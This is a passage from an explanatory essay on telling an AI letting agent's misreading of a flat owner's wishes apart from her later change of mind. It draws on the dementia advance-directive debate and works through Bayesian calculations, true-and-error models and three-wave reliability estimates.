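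Dworkin thought the earlier wish should govern. He distinguished the pleasure people take in their experiences from their convictions about what makes their life as a whole a good one. Margo can still enjoy her days, but she can no longer form or revise such convictions. Her only convictions are those she formed earlier, and overriding them would deny her control over the shape of her life.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued that people who write directives know little about what dementia will be like for them, and can't revise their instructions once they find out. She also argued that many people care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. She concluded that doctors should attend to the current patient, who is contented and has interests of her own. She also questioned whether someone whose memory and personality have changed enough is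 still the same person, in the sense that would give the earlier self authority over the later one.

English law does not fully take either side. A valid refusal binds doctors, as Dworkin would want, but under *Re PW* a patient without capacity can still undo it. In *Re AB*, Poole wrote that it would be troubling to disregard such a patient's objections entirely. This makes it hard to tell whether a court is using the patient's words as evidence that her settled view has changed, or giving weight to her present wishes even if that view hasn't changed.

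Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, asked 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51 about a case like Margo's. Participants imagined themselves, their best friend or a stranger. They first read that the person might develop serious cognitive decline and then an illness that was curable but fatal if untreated. They gave their own or their friend's preference about treatment, or learned the stranger's. After watching a 30-second nature video meant to suggest that time had passed, they read that the person was now in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease and wanted the opposite. They then decided whether the person should have the treatment.

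| Person with dementia | Followed a later wish for treatment | Followed a later wish against treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% |

Most participants followed the later wish, contrary to the traditional view in law and bioethics, but they did so less often when deciding for themselves than for another person. They were also less likely to think that they would still be their "true self" with dementia than that another person would.

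The results may exaggerate how much people respect later wishes as such. To keep the story plausible, Toomey and colleagues described patients who now wanted treatment as generally happy and those who now refused it as generally depressed, so some participants may have been responding to the patient's mood. The earlier wishes were also not in writing, and participants might have given written wishes more weight. A popular view about which wish should govern isn't necessarily correct.

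The gap between self and others is still a useful warning to anyone who judges for somebody else, because they may set aside an earlier instruction that its writer would have wanted kept. The agent can ask about this before the owner leaves: "If you tell me in June that any dog is fine, should I act on it at once, or wait two days and check?" She could still change her mind later, but the agent would know how she wants it to treat a sudden change.

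### A principal who can speak

Unlike O'Connor or Cruzan, the owner comes home and can say what she wants now, so nobody has to infer it from a smile or a board marked "yes" and "no". An adjudicator can ask why she objects, and her answer may lead to evidence that no patient in these cases could have pointed out, such as a message she sent to her sister in May.

The owner can also decide for herself what happens next. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about Margo because she can no longer weigh her two wishes against each other. The owner can, so if she wants no dogs from September onwards, the agent should follow that instruction whatever she wrote in March. But her new instruction doesn't settle whether the agent interpreted her wishes correctly on 9 June.

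Adjudicators should also be careful about borrowing the medical courts' preference for the safer mistake. Those courts lean towards keeping a patient alive because death is final, and nothing about letting a flat is as serious. An adjudicator who resolved every doubt against allowing the dog would be treating an empty flat as harmless, even though the owner had written in March that she would sooner take a small dog than lose another month's rent.

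## Calculating the odds of misreading against change

An adjudicator who has read the log and heard the owner still has to combine the evidence. Suppose the owner left without discussing animals. The agent believed she would accept a tenant with an eight-kilo dog at £900 a month, and took the tenant on 9 June. On 1 September, the owner said no.

Bayes' rule updates probabilities using new evidence. We multiply how likely each explanation was beforehand by how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. We then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 100%.

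The calculation needs three inputs, and the values here are only illustrative. We assume a 30% chance that the agent misread her at departure, since relatives in the surrogate studies were wrong about a third of the time. We assume a 15% chance that she changed her mind by September, in either direction, which is close to HorizonBench's rough rate for a single life event. We also assume a 10% chance that any single answer doesn't match what she wants at the time.

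*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the last figure. In the study, 404 people chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. These rates combine repeats within and across sessions, so they may include some real changes of mind.

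### One answer on return

Here is the calculation for a single "no" in September and no earlier record.

| Her wish at departure, then on return | Probability beforehand | Chance that she says no | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, then no (misreading) | 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 | 0.9 | 0.2295 |
| No, then yes (misreading) | 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 0.1 | 0.0045 |
| Yes, then no (change) | 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105 | 0.9 | 0.0945 |
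| Yes, then yes (noise) | 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595 | 0.1 | 0.0595 |

The products add up to 0.388. Misreading accounts for 60% of this (0.234), change for 24% and noise for 15%. "Misreading" here means that the agent was wrong about her at departure. An agent that read her correctly in March could still be wrong by 9 June if she changed her mind in between.

Now suppose her solicitor opens an answer she sealed before leaving, in which she had said yes to exactly this dog at this rent. She would have given that answer with probability 0.9 if she wanted to accept the dog and 0.1 if she didn't. We multiply the misreading total by 0.1 and the other two by 0.9, which gives 0.0234, 0.0851 and 0.0536. The probability of misreading falls from 60% to 14%, while change rises to 53% and noise to 33%.

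The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. The sealed "yes" is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable if the agent read her correctly as if it misread her. Before we open the envelope, the odds of misreading are 0.234 to 0.154, or about 1.52 to 1. Dividing by 9 gives odds of 0.17 to 1, or a probability of 14%.

If she sealed two independent answers, both yes, and says no twice on her return, the products are:

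misreading: 0.3 × 0.1² × (0.85 × 0.9² + 0.15 × 0.1²) = 0.0021

change: 0.7 × 0.9² × 0.15 × 0.9² = 0.0689

noise: 0.7 × 0.9² × 0.85 × 0.1² = 0.0048

Misreading is now at 3%, change at 91% and noise at 6%.

The sealed answers from March are the main evidence against misreading. Without them, if she said no twice in September, the probability of noise would drop to 2%, but misreading would rise to 69% and change to 29%. Asking her repeatedly on her return can show that she means what she says, but not what she wanted before she left.

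### Changing the inputs

Nobody knows the right inputs for a particular owner, so an adjudicator should check how much the result depends on them. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others fixed. The middle columns are for one sealed "yes" and one "no" on return, and the last column is for two of each.

| Input changed | Misreading | Change | Noise | Change, with two answers at each end |
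|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 53% | 33% | 91% |
| Misreading 10% | 4% | 59% | 37% | 93% |
| Misreading 50% | 28% | 44% | 28% | 88% |
| Change 5% | 23% | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| Change 30% | 8% | 73% | 19% | 96% |
| Error 2% | 4% | 86% | 10% | Over 99% |
| Error 30% | 25% | 22% | 53% | 40% |

In every row, the probability of misreading is below 50%. The relative odds that she changed her mind or gave a stray answer depend heavily on the inputs, especially on how often her answers vary. The last row describes an owner who would say yes to a well-behaved dog on seven days out of ten. For her, even four answers leave a change of mind and a stray answer about equally likely. An adjudicator who can measure only one input should measure her error rate, which takes little effort if she is retested before she leaves.

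### When a "yes" proves nothing

All this assumes that the record could have shown a "no". Suppose the "yes" comes from a form that the company sent with "pets allowed" already ticked, and the company's software ignores any attempt to untick it. The log would show "yes" whatever she wanted, so the likelihood ratio is 1/1 = 1 and the probability of misreading stays at 60%.

Doubts about a record can be partial. If there is a one in five chance that the log would read "yes" regardless, the chance of a "yes" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 if she wanted to accept the dog and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if she didn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3.3, and the probability of misreading rises from 14% to 32%. More entries from the same log can't fix this. However many there are, there is at least a 20% chance that they would all read "yes" regardless, so their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed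 1/0.2 = 5, which is less than that of a single answer in the solicitor's safe. Even at 5, the probability of misreading would be 23%.

An honest record is also useless if the owner had no view to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of evidence that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion. (RLHF trains AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers.) An owner who has never thought about dogs may tick "yes" or "no" almost at random. Her error rate, e, is then close to 50%, so the likelihood ratio, (1 − e)/e, is close to 1.

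If the agent has already read one of the owner's answers, that answer is still evidence of what she wanted, but the agent's agreement with it is not evidence that the agent understands her. An agent that copies twenty of her answers will match all twenty. If one answer in ten is a slip, the agent will also be wrong about what she wanted in two cases, the same two where the record is wrong.

An adjudicator might count such an answer twice. Suppose the company finds that its agents misread 30% of owners in a study where the agents had read the owners' answers. The 30% already reflects what the agents learned from those answers. If an adjudicator then divides the odds by 9 because this owner's file contains a "yes", the same answer counts twice in the agent's favour. This can't happen with an answer that was held back from the agents.

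### Twenty held-back questions

A sealed answer about dogs helps with a dispute about dogs, but most disputes will be about something no sealed answer covers. Twenty sealed answers on other matters can still show how well the agent knew the owner and how much the owner has changed. In September, the solicitor asks the owner the same twenty yes-or-no questions and compares both sets of answers with the agent's forecasts of the March set. Here are possible results for two owners.

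| Matches out of 20 | Owner A | Owner B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecasts and her March answers | 17 | 11 |
| Agent's forecasts and her September answers | 11 | 11 |
| Her March and September answers | 12 | 18 |

The agent matched both owners' September answers equally often, so a company that scored it only against those answers would see no difference between the owners. But the agent was accurate about Owner A in March, and her March and September answers differ on eight questions. If she had not changed her mind and the error rate was 10%, we would expect about 3.6 differences, and eight or more would occur only about 2% of the time. On those eight, the agent matched her March answer seven times and her September answer once. If noise alone had caused the differences, the agent should have matched each set about equally often, and a split at least this uneven would have a 7% chance.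 Owner A has therefore probably changed her mind about several things.

Owner B gave the same answer both times on 18 questions, so neither change nor noise can explain much of the agent's disagreement with her there. The agent matched her on only 10 of the 18, about what coin flips would give, which suggests that it misread her from the start.

These results can replace the inputs we made up. If the agent is right about a share k of an owner's preferences and 10% of her answers are slips, it should match 0.9k + 0.1(1 − k) of her answers. It matched 17 of Owner A's 20, so k is about 94% and the chance of misreading is 6%, instead of the 30% we assumed. Her eight differences imply that about 34% of her preferences changed, by a formula explained in the next section. If Owner A now says no to the dog and there is no sealed answer about dogs, the probabilities are 10% for misreading, 74% for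 change and 16% for noise. For Owner B, k is about 56%. She differed from her own earlier answers less often than a 10% error rate would predict, so we might put the share of her preferences that changed at 5%. The same refusal from her would then give probabilities of 83% for misreading, 6% for change and 12% for noise.

Twenty questions leave a lot of uncertainty, though. The 95% confidence interval for 17 matches out of 20 runs from 62% to 97%. For 11 matches it is 32% to 77%, for 12 it is 36% to 81%, and for 18 it is 68% to 99%.

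Such a test distinguishes extreme explanations much better than moderate ones. One explanation of Owner A's results is that the agent was right about 90% of the owner's preferences, 35% of which then changed. The results are about 230 times as probable under this explanation as under one where the agent was right about 60% and 5% changed, but only about 3.4 times as probable as under one where it was right about 80% and 20% changed. An adjudicator can therefore say that Owner A's results don't look like plain misreading, but not that the agent was nearly perfect.

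Even these ratios hold only if each question is a separate piece of evidence. If Owner A's allergic sister moves in, her answers about dogs, cats, carpets and cleaning may all change at once. Eight changed answers with one cause are weaker evidence of a general change than eight with separate causes. The questions also have to resemble the disputed one, because an agent that can predict her views on rent and repairs may not be able to predict her views on animals.

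### Asking twice in one sitting

The calculations so far rely heavily on the 10% error rate, which can be measured with a true-and-error model. Such a model assumes that a person has a true preference at any given moment and sometimes gives an answer that doesn't match it. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, traces the idea to a 1971 paper by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic.

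The researcher asks each question twice in one sitting, with many other questions in between. Under the model, nobody's true preference changes within a sitting, so any disagreement between the two answers comes from error. The rate of disagreement within a sitting, W, is therefore 2e(1 − e), the formula used earlier for the owner's retest. With a 10% error rate, W is 18%.

Between March and September, the owner may also have changed her mind. If she hasn't, her answers disagree with probability W, as before. If she has, they disagree unless exactly one is a slip, so with probability 1 − W. If the chance of change is c, the rate of disagreement between sittings is

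B = (1 − c)W + c(1 − W) = W + c(1 − 2W).

If c is 15%, B is 0.18 + 0.15 × 0.64 = 27.6%. Solving for c gives c = (B − W)/(1 − 2W), so an owner whose answers disagree 18% of the time within a sitting (W) and 27.6% of the time between sittings (B) has changed 0.096/0.64 = 15% of her preferences. On twenty questions, these rates amount to 3.6 and 5.5 disagreements. A difference of about two could easily be luck, so the method needs far more than twenty questions.

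The pattern of answers can reveal more than the overall rate. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) illustrate this in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* with made-up participants who twice face a choice between a better and a worse gamble in each of 20 blocks of questions. Jane picks the worse gamble in 13 of her 40 answers, and Joe in 12 of his. Jane contradicts herself in 9 blocks, which implies an error rate of 34%. Someone who always prefers the better gamble but errs that often would pick the worse one twice in about 0.34² of blocks, or 2.3 out of 20. Jane does so in 2, so slips could explain all her bad choices. Joe contradicts himself in only 4 blocks, which implies an error rate of 11%. At that rate, slips would produce two bad choices in about 0.25 blocks, but Joe makes two in 4 blocks, so he does prefer the worse gamble some of the time.

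An owner who says yes to dogs in 12 of 40 answers could be like either of them. If her yeses are scattered, she is probably firmly against dogs and sometimes says yes by mistake. If they come in pairs, she would probably welcome a dog on some days.

Answers can also show that the model is wrong. Under the model, slips should go in both directions equally often, but one participant, Jake, contradicts himself 14 times in one direction and only twice in the other, which has a probability of about 0.002. If an owner always says yes to the first version of a question and no to the second, the agent should look for a difference in wording before attributing the contradictions to noise.

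Birnbaum's later example shows how an average can hide a change of mind. Over 20 blocks, somebody picks option A both times in each of the first eight and option B both times in each of the other twelve. They chose B 60% of the time. If each answer were an independent draw at that rate, 48% of the blocks should contain a contradiction, but none does. This person was consistent within every block and changed their mind once. Disagreements also become more common as the gap between blocks grows, which is a sign of real change, since pure noise would not increase with time. Some real participants in his research with Bahra reversed their choices on all 20 problems from one block to another.

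The assumption that preferences stay the same within a sitting can fail in two ways. If the owner remembers her first answer and repeats it, her error rate will look too low and her changes too frequent. To prevent this, Birnbaum and Bahra separated repeats by at least 107 other questions in one of their studies, more than most owners would tolerate. If she is angry all afternoon, she may give the same uncharacteristic answer twice, and the model will count a bad mood as a change of mind. A second sitting in September, a fortnight after the first, is the best protection.

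Some researchers reject the idea that people have a true preference and sometimes choose against it by mistake. In *Psychological Review*, Birnbaum contrasts this idea with the view of Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, who assume that people draw at random from a mixture of preferences each time they choose. On their view, the owner who says yes seven days out of ten isn't making mistakes on the other three.

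### Asking on three occasions

In 1969, the sociologist David Heise published another method, which separates reliability (the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences) from stability (the correlation between what people really want at one time and at another). It requires asking people on three occasions, but only once each time. Because it uses correlations, it suits ratings better than single yes-or-no answers.

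Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, derives the formulas step by step. With two occasions, the correlation between the answers is reliability times stability. That is one equation with two unknowns, so a low correlation could mean noisy answers or real change. A third occasion gives three equations. If R is the reliability, s₁₂ the stability from the first occasion to the second, and s₂₃ the stability from the second to the third, then

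r₁₂ = R × s₁₂

r₂₃ = R × s₂₃

r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves

R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃.

The stabilities follow as s₁₂ = r₁₃/r₂₃ and s₂₃ = r₁₃/r₁₂.

Valera applied this to 74 adults who took a test on family planning before a three-day training course, just after it, and six months later. The correlations were 0.59 between the first two tests, 0.50 between the last two, and 0.30 between the first and third. R is therefore 0.59 × 0.50 / 0.30, or about 0.98. The test was almost free of noise, and the scores moved because the training had changed what people knew. Someone who had only the first two sets of scores might have concluded from the 0.59 that the test was poor.

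For the flat, the owner could rate forty possible tenants from 0 to 10 in March, June and September. If the correlations are 0.729 from March to June, 0.648 from June to September and 0.583 from March to September, her reliability is 0.81 and her stabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, so her views shifted more after June than before. Somebody should subtract the average landlord's rating of each tenant before calculating the correlations. Almost every landlord dislikes a tenant with a record of unpaid rent, and this agreement would make any owner look more reliable and more stable than she is.

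Heise's method assumes that reliability is the same on all three occasions and that errors on one occasion are unrelated to errors on another. It also assumes that what she wanted in March affects what she wants in September only through what she wanted in June. The last assumption fails if she stops liking dogs for a few weeks in June and returns to her old view.

Hout and Hastings suspect a failure of this kind in the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010 (*Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, 2012). During the recession, people who were out of work in 2008 were probably more likely to find a job by 2010 if they had had one in 2006, so the method can't separate noise from change in their employment. Across 265 questions, average reliability was 0.88 for facts and 0.66 for attitudes, which suggests an owner's views on dogs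 will be noisier than her account of her mortgage.

The estimates can also be impossible. Reliability can't exceed 1, but for one question Hout and Hastings got 10.0. The formula divides by r₁₃, so the estimate can become huge when answers on the first and third occasions are nearly unrelated. Valera got a stability above 1 in a study of 30 school students. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that the estimates can vary enormously from sample to sample, especially when stability is low, and that small departures from the assumption about June can bias them badly. Forty ratings from one owner therefore give only a rough indication. A company with a thousand owners could more safely use the method to estimate typical rates of noise and change, then use those rates in Bayes' rule.

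### What the evidence can't separate

If the owner answers a question once in March and once in September, and the answers differ, the answers alone can't show whether she changed her mind. A disagreement rate of 27.6% between occasions fits a 10% error rate with 15% change, a 16.5% error rate with no change, or no errors with 27.6% change equally well. We could separate error from change in the calculation at the start of this section only because we supplied the error rate from outside.

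The wording of the questions can also make it harder to tell misreading from change. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), which brings together 323 experiments, points out that any test of whether preferences are stable also tests another assumption, such as whether two ways of asking are equally noisy. If the sealed form asked the owner to choose between tenants and the solicitor later asks what rent she would want from each, a mismatch may come from the change of format. The September questions should therefore repeat the March ones word for word.

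Another gap arises when no record shows when a change of mind happened. With one sealed "yes" and one "no" on return, the probability that the agent misread her in March is 14%. If we also count changes of mind before 9 June, and assume the change was equally likely on any day since 14 March, the probability that the agent was wrong when it acted is 41%. Adding a second answer at each end raises this to 49%, because it makes us more confident that she changed her mind but not about when. Adding a single "yes" from 1 June instead, with one answer at each end, lowers it to 10%.

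Finally, the record and the agent may share a mistake. Suppose the sealed form asked whether she would "accept a dog", and she took this to mean a dog that visits. The agent forecast yes and she answered yes, but she would not let to a tenant who keeps a dog. Asking her again won't reveal this, because she will misunderstand the question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem among people who rate how "helpful" AI answers are. Someone who always takes the word to mean "informative" will be very consistent, so a consistency test can't show that the question was meant to measure something else.

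Such mistakes also make repeated answers weaker evidence. Two independent yeses, each with a 10% error rate, have a combined likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. If half of that 10% comes from misunderstandings that repeat, the ratio falls to about 16. The remedy is to ask in a different way, for example by describing a particular tenant and his spaniel, and to have someone other than the agent write the question.

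### How sure to be before acting

How high a probability has to be depends on what somebody plans to do with it. Let F be the cost of acting on an explanation that turns out to be false, and M the cost of failing to act on one that is true. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the explanation is above

F / (F + M).

Suppose the owner is considering a rule that the agent must ask her before every future letting. If the agent understood her, the rule costs her perhaps £100 in delays. If it misread her, going without the rule might cost her £900 through another bad choice. The rule is therefore worth imposing if the probability of misreading is above 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. With one sealed "yes", that probability is 14%, so she should impose the rule even though the agent probably read her correctly.

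Whether the company should pay £2,000 for the carpet is a separate question, which depends on the probability that the agent was wrong on 9 June. The threshold is 50%, much like the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", because wrongly making the company pay is about as bad as wrongly leaving the owner with the bill. With no record, the probability would be 72%, which is over the threshold. The sealed "yes" lowers it to 41%, and the answer from 1 June lowers it to 10%. Even above 50%, the owner would still have to show that the agent was at fault.

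Whether the inputs are worth arguing about also depends on the threshold. With one answer at each end, the probability of misreading at departure ranged from 4% to 28% in the table of changed inputs. All of those values are well below 50%, so a decision with a 50% threshold would be the same whichever row is right. But they fall on both sides of 10%, so whether the owner should make the agent ask first depends on numbers nobody has measured. If a second sealed answer is in the solicitor's safe, it would be easier to open it than to debate whether the agent's chance of misreading her was 10% or 30%.
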